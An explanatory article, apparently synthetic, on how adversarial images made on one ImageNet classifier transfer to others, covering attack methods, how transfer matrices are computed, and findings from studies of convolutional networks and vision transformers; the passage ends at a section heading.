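# Pairwise adversarial transfer across large collections of ImageNet classifiers

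## What a transfer matrix records and how it is computed

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and reported that images altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on different pictures. Researchers call this transfer. It matters for security because an attacker with no access to a company's classifier can prepare images on a public network and send them to the company's.

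A transfer matrix records how well attacks on each network in a collection work on the others. Researchers attack each network, test the altered images on all the others, and enter the results in a table with one row per attacked network and one column per tested network. The largest tables use classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and usually draw test images from its validation set of 50,000 pictures. Comparing dozens of networks in one table lets researchers test whether attacks transfer mainly between networks of similar design, whether accurate, deep or large networks are easier to fool, and whether attacks made on them transfer better. The answers depend a good deal on how the researchers computed the entries.

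### How an attack makes an adversarial image

The source model is the network the attacker uses to make the adversarial image. Many papers call it the "surrogate" or "substitute". The target model, or "victim", is the network that receives the finished image. When the two are the same network, the attack is white-box.

A perturbation budget, written ε, caps the size of the alteration. In most transfer studies, the cap applies to each pixel, so no colour value may move up or down by more than ε. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight brightness levels. The distortion is the change actually made, which can be smaller than the budget. Szegedy and colleagues set no budget and searched for the smallest distortion that would change the label. A later matrix of 48 models also scores transfer by distortion.

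The simplest budgeted attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, f the source model and x′ the adversarial image. The loss L grows as the source model assigns less probability to the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each colour value in the image, equal to the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry and moves every colour value by ε in that direction.

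Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε can shift the output by εmn. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so even a tiny ε can produce a large shift. They also changed the label that GoogLeNet, an early ImageNet network, gave to a photograph by altering its pixel values by about the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

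Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned the single step into many small ones. Their version, now usually called I-FGSM, starts from x₀ = x and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)))

where α is the step size. The attack computes a fresh gradient at every step. Clip pushes any colour value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keeps every value between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by one brightness level per step and set the number of steps by a rule of thumb, which gives 20 steps for a budget of 16 levels.

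*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that uses the same update as I-FGSM but usually starts from a random point inside the budget. With a per-pixel limit, projecting an image back into the allowed region is the same as clipping it. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) found that I-FGSM and PGD give similar transfer results, with PGD slightly weaker in most cases.

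Two variants are common in the transfer literature. The momentum method, MI-FGSM (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*), steps along a running sum of past gradients, so that one unusual gradient does not change the attack's direction much. The input-diversity method (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*) randomly resizes and pads the image before computing some of the gradients. This usually helps transfer, but *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that the resizing hurts transfer when the source is a robust network.

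The values in a transfer matrix depend heavily on the attack. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made adversarial images on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and the unrelated VGG-16 on 54.6%. Ten steps of I-FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% but VGG-16 on only 36.5%. Adding momentum to I-FGSM raised these rates to 99.9% and 57.9%. Xie and colleagues attribute I-FGSM's lower transfer rate to overfitting, in which many greedy steps tailor the image to the source network's weights and partly exploit properties that no other network has. Matrices made with one step and with fifty are therefore not comparable cell by cell, even for the same networks.

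All these attacks are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label, and its update subtracts the gradient of the loss for that label instead of adding the gradient for the correct one. Kurakin and colleagues chose the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. Images made by targeted attacks transfer far less often. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) notes that many large model-to-model comparisons count only untargeted success and don't examine which wrong label the target model predicted.

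### The networks in the tables

An architecture family is a group of networks that share a design and differ mainly in depth (the number of layers) or width. The older families are all convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the image or the previous layer's output. VGG networks are the simplest, with 16 or 19 layers built on 3 × 3 filters. Inception networks apply filters of several sizes in parallel and join their outputs. ResNets add shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, which makes very deep networks trainable. DenseNets extend this idea by connecting every layer in a block to all later layers in that block.

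The vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches, commonly 16 × 16 pixels, and uses self-attention, in which every patch draws information from every other. Swin is a transformer that starts with smaller 4 × 4 patches, restricts attention to local windows and merges patches in deeper layers. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows Swin's 4 × 4 first layer and several other components, which makes it a useful test case for how to define an architecture family.

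### Filling in the table

Researchers usually take their networks from a model zoo, a public collection of trained networks such as the PyTorch Image Models library (timm). They then compute the transfer matrix for n networks as follows.

1. Run every network on the unaltered images and note which ones it labels correctly. The share it gets right is its clean accuracy.
2. Fix one attack, one budget, one step size and one number of steps for all sources.
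3. Attack every image on the first network and store the results. Repeat for each of the other networks, always starting from the unaltered images.
4. Convert each stored image to the input size of each target and run the target on it.
5. For each pair, compute the fooling rate, the share of adversarial images that the target misclassifies (many papers say "attack success rate"), and enter it in the source's row and the target's column.

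The diagonal of a transfer matrix holds the white-box results, where the source and target are the same network. For n networks, the other n(n − 1) cells hold the transfer results, which makes 306 cells for 18 networks and 4,692 for 69.

*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives an idea of the computation involved. It used 69 networks from timm and 5,000 images, a tenth of the validation set, and ran 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. Attacking every image on every network takes 69 × 5,000 × 50 = 17.25 million gradient passes. Testing each adversarial image on the 68 other networks takes 69 × 68 × 5,000 = 23.46 million forward passes. A gradient pass runs the network forwards and then backwards, which takes at least about as much computation as two forward passes, so generating the images still takes more computation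 than testing them.

Doubling the number of networks would double the gradient passes to 34.5 million and quadruple the forward passes to about 94.5 million. FGSM would cut the attack on 69 networks to 345,000 gradient passes, but would give the weaker white-box results described above.

Published tables follow different conventions. For untargeted attacks, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports the target model's accuracy on the adversarial images, so a low number means strong transfer. For targeted attacks, it reports a matching rate, which is the share of images to which the target gives the attacker's chosen label, so a high number means strong transfer.

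### Which images to count

Researchers have used at least three denominators for the fooling rate: the number of images that the source classifies correctly, the number that both networks in the pair classify correctly, and the number that every network in the collection classifies correctly.

The easiest method is to count only the images that the source classifies correctly, since this requires no check on the target. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used this method in its main experiments on 18 models. However, an inaccurate target misclassifies some of these images even before the attack.

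Suppose a source model classifies 1,000 images correctly. Before any attack, one target mislabels 50 of them and a less accurate target mislabels 300. An attack then makes each target mislabel 20% of the images it had classified correctly, and the original errors remain. The more accurate target now mislabels 50 + 190 = 240 images, a fooling rate of 24%. The less accurate one mislabels 300 + 140 = 440, a rate of 44%. The attack was equally effective on both targets, so the 20-point gap comes entirely from errors they made before it.

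One of the earliest transfer tables, which Szegedy and colleagues made for six small networks that classify handwritten digits, has an example of this. One of the networks, a linear classifier, mislabelled 21% of the unaltered training digits. Its error rate was 21.1% on adversarial images made on a more complex network, which itself made no training errors. There was probably almost no transfer, though 21.1% would suggest moderate transfer if read as a fooling rate. The table's rows for random noise help to expose such cases, since noise several times larger than the adversarial change gave the same classifier an error rate of 22.7%.

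Clean accuracy can vary widely within a collection of ImageNet classifiers. Among the networks studied by Su and colleagues, it ranged from 41.5% to 82.7%. The least accurate network therefore mislabels at least about half of the images that the most accurate one classifies correctly, even without an attack.

Counting only the images that both networks classify correctly removes this head start. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) chose this rule in *TREND*, as did Hwang and colleagues. *TREND* was partly concerned with the opposite distortion. A raw count of images that flip from right to wrong makes an accurate target look more vulnerable, because it has more correct answers to lose. Dividing by the number of images that both networks classified correctly deals with both problems. However, each cell is then based on its own set of images, so two cells in the same row may differ partly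 because one pair shares easier images than the other.

The strictest rule keeps only images that every network in the collection classifies correctly. Xie and colleagues drew 5,000 such images from the validation set, reasoning that attacking an already misclassified image reveals little. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses 5,000 in each ImageNet experiment, and Li and colleagues use the same number. Under this rule, every cell of the matrix is computed on the same images, and every target starts with no errors.

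Keeping only the images that every network classifies correctly leaves fewer images as the collection grows. Of the 1,000 images that Su and colleagues sampled, only 327 were classified correctly by all 18 networks. With 327 images, a fooling rate of 40% has a sampling error of about five points either way (at the 95% level), compared with about 1.4 points with 5,000 images. Adding a network also means filtering the images again and recomputing the old cells, because the new network makes different mistakes. Li and colleagues gave this as their reason for publishing the target's accuracy instead of a success rate.

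The images that even the weakest network classifies correctly are the easy ones, and they may not transfer like the rest. A fooling rate measured only on them may be too low for ordinary images. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) gives separate model-to-model tables for "fragile" and "hard" images, two groups identified by testing images with non-adversarial changes.

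Some researchers compute the fooling rate over only the adversarial images that fooled the source, as Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) do in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*. If an attack on 1,000 images fools the source on 500 and the target on 300, and 250 images fool both, the rate is 30% over all images but 50% (250 of 500) under this definition. The two rates are nearly equal for I-FGSM and PGD, which fool ordinary sources almost every time, but can differ widely for FGSM.

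### When networks take images of different sizes

Many ImageNet networks expect images of 224 × 224 pixels, but Inception-v3, for example, takes 299 × 299. Transferring an adversarial image from one to the other requires resizing, cropping or padding it, and each of these interferes with the attack.

Resizing an image blends neighbouring pixels, which can partly cancel an adversarial change because such changes are often fine patterns of small increases and decreases. Su and colleagues found that resizing can cut transfer significantly. They instead cropped the centre of the image when the target took smaller inputs and added a white border when it took larger ones. Cropping leaves the remaining pixels unchanged but discards the others. A 224-pixel crop keeps only 56% of the area of a 299-pixel image. A crop or border can also make an image harder to recognise even without an attack, so a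 fair count requires cropping or bordering the unaltered images in the same way. Hwang and colleagues resized their images but left out networks with unusually small or large inputs, which limits the effect of resizing.

Many networks come with a fixed routine for preparing images. ResNet-50's routine, for instance, scales each image to 256 × 256 and crops the central 224 × 224. Earlier transfer studies had often skipped this step and fed adversarial images directly to the target. When Li and colleagues restored each target's own routine, the targets' average accuracy on I-FGSM images made with ResNet-50 rose from 86.16% to 87.79%. Every target had classified the unaltered images correctly, so these accuracies correspond to average fooling rates of 13.84% and 12.21%, a drop of about an eighth.

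That correction is modest on average, but it may differ between pairs of models. Networks in the same family often share an input size, so adversarial images usually pass between them unchanged, while images sent to another family are more often resized or cropped. Some of the apparent advantage of transfer within a family could therefore come from image handling alone.

No method fully solves the problem of comparing attacks on networks that prepare their inputs differently. The ImageNet leaderboard of *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for networks built to resist attack, counts resolution and cropping as part of a network's design and allows the same maximum change of 4/255 per pixel for every network. *RobustBench* acknowledges that the attacks are still not fully comparable.

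### Reading rows and columns

Two averages summarize the finished table. A network's source strength is the mean of its row, excluding the diagonal cell, and measures how well attacks made on it fool the other networks. Its target vulnerability is the mean of its column, also excluding the diagonal, and measures how easily attacks made on the others fool it. Ravikumar and colleagues use these averages to choose networks. An attacker, who controls only the source, would pick the network with the highest row mean, and a defender, who controls only the target, would pick the one with the lowest column mean.

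The table below shows invented fooling rates, in per cent, for two networks from family A and two from family B.

| Source (row), target (column) | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Source strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 80 | 40 | 30 | 50.0 |
| A2 | 70 | – | 30 | 20 | 40.0 |
| B1 | 30 | 40 | – | 60 | 43.3 |
| B2 | 20 | 30 | 70 | – | 40.0 |
| Target vulnerability | 40.0 | 50.0 | 46.7 | 36.7 | |

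A1 is the strongest source, with an average of (80 + 40 + 30) / 3 = 50 across its row. A2 is the most vulnerable target, with an average of (80 + 40 + 30) / 3 = 50 down its column, yet it ties with B2 as the weakest source. A network can be easy to fool without being a good source of attacks, or the reverse. Transfer also depends on direction, since the entry for attacks from A1 on A2 is 80, but the entry for attacks from A2 on A1 is only 70. The score that Hwang and colleagues use to compare architectures is symmetric, so it merges the two directions into one number.

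We can measure the effect of family by sorting the cells into two groups. The four cells that pair networks of the same family (80, 70, 60 and 70) have a mean of 70, while the other eight, which pair A with B, have a mean of 30. In this small example, an attack is more than twice as likely to succeed within a family as outside it.

Because of that gap, the row means depend on which networks are in the collection. Suppose the collection gains a third network from family A, called A3, which A1 fools at 80 and B1 fools at 35. The source strength of A1 rises from 50 to (80 + 40 + 30 + 80) / 4 = 57.5, while that of B1 falls from 43.3 to (30 + 40 + 60 + 35) / 4 = 41.25. The difference between them grows from under 7 points to more than 16 because of the added member of A1's family, with no change to A1, B1 or any attack.

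Adding a model can even reverse the ranking of two sources. Suppose the newcomer belongs to family B instead, and A1 fools it at a rate of 35 while B1 fools it at a rate of 60. A1's average then drops to 46.25 and B1's rises to 47.5. In the same way, a collection with a dozen ResNets and two transformers will tend to favour ResNets as sources. It will also tend to make them look vulnerable as targets, because so many of the attacks in their columns come from other ResNets.

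One remedy is to average within each family first and then across families. A1 fools its own family at 80 and family B at 35, which gives 57.5. B1 fools its own family at 60 and family A at 35, which gives 47.5. Both averages stay the same whichever new model is added to the collection. However, this method requires assigning each network to a family, and some assignments are debatable. ConvNeXt, for example, uses convolutions but resembles Swin in many of its parts.

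## Pairwise tests among convolutional networks, 2016 to 2018

Two groups published transfer matrices for ImageNet networks in 2016 and disagreed about whether attacks transfer mainly between similar designs. A third study followed in 2018 with a larger matrix. All three studies used convolutional networks, and the best network in the 2016 matrices classified about three-quarters of the validation images correctly.

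### Two small matrices from 2016

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, tested eight networks: AlexNet (an eight-layer network from 2012), VGG-16, VGG-19, two separately trained copies of GoogLeNet (the first Inception network), and ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. They chose ten training images from each of the 1,000 classes, keeping only images that all eight networks classified correctly. For each image, they computed one direction of change from the source network's gradient, then enlarged the change until that network's label flipped, so each adversarial image had roughly the smallest change in that direction that would fool its source.

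Few of these images fooled other networks. When the perturbation followed the sign of the gradient, as in FGSM, 29.00% of the images made on VGG-16 fooled VGG-19, and the reverse rate was 27.59%. Between the two copies of GoogLeNet, the rates were 14.23% and 12.88%. Images made on ResNet-101 fooled ResNet-50 12.13% of the time, and the reverse rate was 7.97%. Rozsa and colleagues concluded that adversarial images transfer mainly between similar networks and that the security threat was moderate at most.

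The transfer rates were low largely because the changes to the images were small. An image that only just crosses its source network's decision boundary has little chance of crossing another network's. The size of the changes also differed between sources, which makes the sources hard to compare. To fool VGG-16 with a photograph of a tiger shark, one method changed no colour value by more than one brightness level, while ResNet-152 required changes of up to nine. Images made on AlexNet almost never transferred and those made on ResNets transferred more widely, but the ResNet images had the largest changes. Rozsa and colleagues suggest that these larger changes explain the wider transfer.

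*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* used far larger changes. It covers five networks and 100 validation images that all five classified correctly. The attack ran an optimiser for 100 steps on each image with no fixed budget, and produced an average distortion of about 23 brightness levels, measured as the root mean square of the changes to the colour values. Subtracting the published accuracies from 100 gives these fooling rates, in per cent:

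| Source (row), target (column) | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | Source strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | – | 87 | 82 | 81 | 89 | 84.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 81 | – | 79 | 79 | 88 | 81.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 77 | 80 | – | 79 | 82 | 79.5 |
| VGG-16 | 78 | 83 | 83 | – | 95 | 84.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 61 | 62 | 66 | 81 | – | 67.5 |
| Target vulnerability | 74.3 | 78.0 | 77.5 | 80.0 | 88.5 | |

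The table shows no sign that attacks transfer better between models of the same family. The six cells that pair one ResNet with another average 81%, and the six cells for ResNet attacks on VGG-16 and GoogLeNet average 83%. With 100 images, a rate near 80% has a sampling error of about eight points either way, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. GoogLeNet's weakness as a source is too large to attribute to sampling error, as is the gap between VGG-16's attacks on GoogLeNet (95%) and GoogLeNet's attacks on VGG-16 (81%).

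The same five networks do show a family effect when the changes are small. In a second run with an average distortion of 1.2 to 1.6 levels, the mean fooling rate fell from 80% to 8%. Images made to fool one ResNet also fooled another 11.5% of the time, but fooled VGG-16 and GoogLeNet 4.7% of the time. This partly reconciles the two 2016 papers, because a large enough change pushes an image across most networks' boundaries, whatever their design, and can hide the family effect.

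A large change to an image can cause errors even when it isn't computed from gradients. Random noise of about 23 levels made the five networks mislabel between 14% and 33% of the images. The noise affected GoogLeNet most, and GoogLeNet was also the most vulnerable target in the matrix, so some of its vulnerability is probably a general sensitivity to altered images.

Targeted attacks, by contrast, rarely transferred. The network used to make the images gave all of them the attacker's chosen label, but the other four networks did so only 0% to 4% of the time, with a mean of 1.6%. Larger distortions did not raise this rate. When untargeted images made on VGG-16 fooled two networks, however, the two often gave the same wrong label, in 13% to 40% of cases, although 999 wrong labels were possible. Agreement between two ResNets ranged from 29% to 40%, while no pair from different families exceeded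 23%. Similarity within a family therefore appears in the wrong labels, though not in the fooling rates at this distortion.

Attacking several networks at once made the chosen label transfer much more often. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* optimised each image against four of the networks and tested it on the fifth. The fifth network gave the chosen label in 11% to 46% of cases, depending on which network was left out. The average distortion was also higher, at about 30 levels. Clarifai, a commercial service, gave labels unrelated to the picture for 76% of the images made this way, compared with 57% of those made on VGG-16 alone. The Clarifai figures depend on human judgement because the service uses its own set of labels.

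### Eighteen networks and 306 pairs

Su and colleagues expanded the comparison to 18 networks in seven families: AlexNet, two VGGs, five Inception networks, three ResNets, three DenseNets, three MobileNets (small networks for phones) and NASNet, which uses building blocks designed by a search algorithm. This gives 306 ordered pairs, 40 of them within a family. They randomly sampled 1,000 images from the validation set and, for each source network, attacked only the images it classified correctly.

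They used four attacks. Besides FGSM and I-FGSM, they ran the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which has no fixed budget and minimises

λ · f(x′, t) + ‖x′ − x‖²

where t is the wrong label that the attacker wants. The second term is the squared size of the change. The first falls as the network's score for t rises relative to its highest score for any other label, and stops falling once t leads by a margin κ, which the attacker sets. A larger κ produces an image that the source misclassifies more confidently, at the cost of a larger change. The fourth attack, EAD-L1, adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes.

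The main I-FGSM matrix uses ε = 0.3. The paper gives no unit, but its formulas for C&W and EAD-L1 restrict colour values to between 0 and 1. On that scale, 0.3 is about 76/255, nearly five times the 16/255 limit used in many later studies. The supplementary matrices use 0.1 and 0.2, or about 25/255 and 51/255, which also exceed that limit.

Changes of this size can fool a network even when they are random. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* reports that random noise of about 37 levels made GoogLeNet mislabel 64% of images and ResNet-152 33%. Su and colleagues describe no noise control for their matrices, so some of the untargeted transfer they report may be due to the size of the change alone.

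#### The VGG rows and the family blocks

Adversarial images made on the two VGG networks fooled other networks much more often than images from any other source, so the VGG rows form visible stripes in the heatmaps that Su and colleagues published. The stripes appear for every attack, for both targeted and untargeted images, and at all three I-FGSM budgets. The result is more striking because each VGG network has only one relative in the collection, while an Inception network has four, which should raise its average if attacks transfer best within a family. Su and colleagues tentatively credit VGG's simple convolutional design, on which later networks built.

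Untargeted I-FGSM images transferred between ResNets of different depths, between DenseNets, and between the two VGGs at rates close to 100%, but rates from DenseNets and ResNets to other architectures could be much lower. This family effect is far stronger than in either 2016 matrix. The large budget cannot explain the difference, because a large budget tends to raise transfer between all models.

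Transfer also depended on direction: images made on VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, but images made on Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG. The two networks have similar clean accuracy (71.5% and 73.9%), so errors on unaltered images cannot explain the gap. The five-network matrix from 2016 has the same asymmetry between VGG-16 and GoogLeNet.

Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, checked the VGG result with a different design. They compared VGG-16 and VGG-19 with three Inception-type networks on 496 images from five classes. All five networks classified each image correctly with at least 98% confidence. Every network received 224 × 224 pixel images, so no adversarial image needed cropping or resizing before transfer. The VGG networks were again the stronger sources for FGSM, I-FGSM and C&W attacks.

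The advantage of VGG over Inception networks is therefore well supported. Its advantage over ResNets is less certain, because VGG-16 ties with ResNet-152 as the strongest source in the 2016 table. That table covers only 100 images, and it uses a different attack and older versions of ResNet than the 18-network matrix.

#### How the attacks ranked

For untargeted adversarial images, Su and colleagues rank FGSM first in transfer, followed by I-FGSM, EAD-L1 and C&W. I-FGSM images transferred better when the attack ran for fewer steps. Increasing κ improved transfer for EAD-L1, but its images still transferred far less well than those from I-FGSM.

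This ranking reflects both the direction in which each attack changes an image and the size of the change. FGSM moves almost every colour value by the full ε, while C&W is designed to change the image as little as possible. Petrov and Hospedales separated the two factors by running each attack with strong settings and then clipping the results to a common limit per pixel. With a limit of 20 brightness levels, the strongest FGSM source, a pair of VGG networks attacked together, had an average fooling rate of 63%, and the strongest C&W source, VGG-19, had 62%. The two attacks were also within a percentage point of each other at limits of 10, 30 and 40 levels. These averages include the source networks, so they overstate transfer to other networks, but they suggest that C&W came last in 2018 largely because its images had been changed less.

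#### Identifying a hidden network

Because many attacks worked best within a family, Su and colleagues proposed using transfer to identify a hidden network's design, though their paper reports no test of the method. An investigator would make adversarial images on one known network from each family, send them to the hidden network and record the fooling rates. For example, if the images made on a DenseNet fooled the hidden network unusually often, that would suggest it is also a DenseNet.

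Identifying a hidden network's family by the source with the highest transfer rate would have failed on the 2016 table. If the hidden network were ResNet-50, the method would wrongly pick VGG, because adversarial images made on VGG-16 fool ResNet-50 83% of the time, compared with 82% for ResNet-152 and 79% for ResNet-101. Adjusting for each source's usual strength would make the comparison fairer, since images from a VGG network fool most targets. Smaller perturbations would also help, because the ResNets resembled each other more at low distortion. The comparison could include the wrong labels as well as the number of errors, since pairs of ResNets agreed on wrong labels more often than other pairs did.

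### Errors that the attack did not cause

Su and colleagues' fooling rates include each target's errors on unaltered images. Even if NASNet's attack did nothing, its row would show at least about 50% for the smallest MobileNet and about 31% for AlexNet. Comparisons of target vulnerability across the 18 columns are therefore unreliable.

Cropping makes the problem worse for the MobileNets. The number at the end of a MobileNet's name is its input width in pixels. The smallest takes 128 × 128 images, so it receives only the central third of the area of a 224-pixel adversarial image.

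The findings about sources hold up better. A weak target adds errors to every source's row, so it cannot by itself make the VGG rows stand out. If anything, the count slightly disadvantages VGG, because the VGG networks are less accurate than most of the others. The images they classify correctly therefore tend to be easier, and targets make fewer errors of their own on easier images. Errors on unaltered images also cannot produce rates near 100% between ResNets that classify more than 75% of those images correctly.

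Su and colleagues repeated part of their work on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, and they describe the results as consistent. The repeated measurements cover white-box distortion under I-FGSM and C&W but include no new transfer matrix. The check therefore supports their claims about accuracy and distortion, but does not test their transfer rates.

### Accuracy and white-box distortion

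The best-known claim in Su and colleagues is that robustness falls as accuracy rises. To measure robustness, they ran white-box attacks with a random wrong label as the goal and searched for the smallest change that succeeded. For I-FGSM, the line they fitted is

distortion = 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(1 − accuracy)

where distortion is the largest change to any colour value, on the scale from 0 to 1, and 1 − accuracy is the error rate. AlexNet has an error rate of 43.1%, so the line predicts a distortion of 0.038, or nearly ten brightness levels. NASNet's error rate of 17.3% gives 0.011, or about three levels. Halving the error rate always subtracts 0.029 × ln 2 = 0.020, whatever the starting accuracy. The line reaches zero at an accuracy of 88.2%, which means that the relation cannot continue far beyond the networks in the sample.

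Su and colleagues fitted this line to only six of the 18 networks: AlexNet, the two VGGs, ResNet-152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet. These form what they call the Pareto frontier, where no other network in the collection beats any of them on both accuracy and distortion. Choosing networks this way guarantees a downward slope, so the data could determine only the line's steepness and shape. The slope must be downward because a network is left off the frontier if a more accurate one also needs a larger distortion.

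Among the networks off the frontier, lower accuracy does not always come with greater robustness. MobileNet-0.50-160 has a clean accuracy of only 59.1% and is still one of the easiest networks to fool. Within the ResNets, accuracy rises with depth from 75.6% to 77.8%, and fooling the deeper networks took slightly larger changes per pixel. Su and colleagues observed that networks in the same family have similar robustness despite large differences in size, and concluded that architecture matters more than the number of parameters.

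Rozsa and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about accuracy two years earlier. In their experiments, more accurate networks generally needed larger changes to be fooled. VGG-16 was easy to fool and ResNet-152 was hard. Both results concern white-box distortion, not transfer, but the studies used different attacks. Rozsa and colleagues computed the gradient once and followed it in a straight line until the network gave any wrong label, though one of their three methods also pushed towards the most similar class. Su and colleagues recomputed the gradient at every step and aimed for a random label.

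A straight-line search can miss a nearby boundary when the gradient changes direction. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* shows an example in which an image moves steadily along VGG-16's gradient while ResNet-152's prediction switches from right to wrong and back several times. If gradients change direction more quickly in ResNets than in AlexNet, a straight-line search would overstate the distance to a ResNet's boundary, which would explain why Rozsa and colleagues found ResNets harder to fool. Neither paper tests this. Iterative attacks come closer to finding the smallest change that fools a network, so the 2018 distortions are probably the better measurements, though the general law drawn from them is based on six selected networks.

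Neither result shows whether accurate networks are easier targets for transfer. White-box distortion measures the distance to a network's boundary in a direction chosen for that network, whereas a transferred image is perturbed in a direction chosen for another. In the same 2016 study, the gradients of the five networks were almost orthogonal to each other for most images. A network may therefore have a close boundary along its own gradient but a distant one along the source's, so the success rates in its column of a transfer matrix can still be low.

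Comparing column averages with clean accuracy would address the question more directly. In the five-network table, where clean errors don't affect the averages, ResNet-152 is the most accurate network and the hardest to fool, with an average of 74.3%. GoogLeNet is slightly more accurate than VGG-16 but easier to fool, with an average of 88.5% compared with 80.0% for VGG-16. Because the table covers only five networks, three of them ResNets, it can't be used to separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of family.

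## Larger matrices that include vision transformers

Model zoos began to include vision transformers in late 2020, which let researchers test whether attacks transfer between them and convolutional networks. The largest matrix in this section, from 2023, covers 36 networks. A 2021 matrix covers only seven, but the values of all its cells were published.

### Seven networks in three groups

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, compared three ViTs, two Big Transfer (BiT) models and two ordinary ResNets. BiT models are also ResNets, but they and the ViTs were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images in 21,000 classes. The ViTs were one ViT-B, which has 12 layers, and two ViT-Ls, which have 24. One ViT-L takes images of 512 × 512 pixels instead of 224 × 224.

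For each pair of networks, they selected 1,000 images that both classified correctly, so errors on unaltered images don't affect the results. They ran FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM with a budget of about 16/255 and entered the highest of the three fooling rates, in per cent:

| Source (row), target (column) | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-L (512) | BiT-50 | BiT-152x4 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | Source strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
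| ViT-B | – | 89.1 | 39.6 | 40.8 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 40.1 | 46.8 |
| ViT-L | 90.9 | – | 64.5 | 40.0 | 26.9 | 43.7 | 40.8 | 51.1 |
| ViT-L (512) | 28.0 | 43.4 | – | 34.3 | 26.3 | 28.4 | 23.2 | 30.6 |
| BiT-50 | 9.8 | 8.4 | 11.8 | – | 24.9 | 24.7 | 18.7 | 16.4 |
| BiT-152x4 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 13.5 | 28.0 | – | 15.1 | 12.0 | 14.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 55.3 | 24.4 | – | 86.7 | 39.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9 | 22.1 | 26.6 | 54.1 | 26.8 | 89.4 | – | 40.8 |
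| Target vulnerability | 31.1 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 42.1 | 26.1 | 40.9 | 36.9 | |

One passage of the paper describes the table's rows as targets, but the caption and the worked examples treat them as sources.

Mahmood and colleagues concluded that adversarial images rarely transfer between the three groups. The rates also depend heavily on direction. Attacks made on ViTs fool the four convolutional networks 34.7% of the time on average, compared with 16.8% for attacks in the other direction. ViT attacks also fool the ResNets more often than BiT attacks do (36.7% against 17.6%), although BiT models and ResNets are both convolutional.

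The BiT models are weak sources for every target, including each other, even though PGD and MI-FGSM both reduced the BiT models' own accuracy to 0%. Sharing ImageNet-21K pretraining with the ViTs did not help BiT attacks transfer to them. These attacks fool ViTs at rates of 7.6% to 13.5%, compared with 18.8% to 26.6% for attacks from the ResNets, which had no such pretraining.

Image size seems to matter as well. Adversarial examples transfer between the two ViTs that take 224-pixel images about 90% of the time. Between the two ViT-Ls, which share a design but take images of different sizes, the rates are 64.5% and 43.4%. Resizing probably accounts for part of the drop, though the two networks also have different weights.

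How vulnerable a network looks depends on the choice of source networks. The four convolutional sources fool ViT-B at a mean rate of 16.9%, and the other three convolutional networks fool ResNet-152 at a mean rate of 39.1%, so ViT-B looks much safer when all the sources are convolutional. When all the sources are ViTs, ResNet-152 looks safer, with a mean rate of 34.7% compared with about 59% for ViT-B.

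Many images can fool both of two networks even when attacks transfer poorly between them. Mahmood and colleagues tested a defence that picks either ViT-L (512) or BiT-152x4 at random for each image. If an attack always fools ViT-L and transfers to BiT-152x4 at the 26.3% in the table, it should beat this defence about 63% of the time. An attack that combined the gradients of both networks succeeded 91.8% of the time. Images that fool both networks are common, but an attack on only one of them usually doesn't find them.

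### The 36-network heatmap in ARES-Bench

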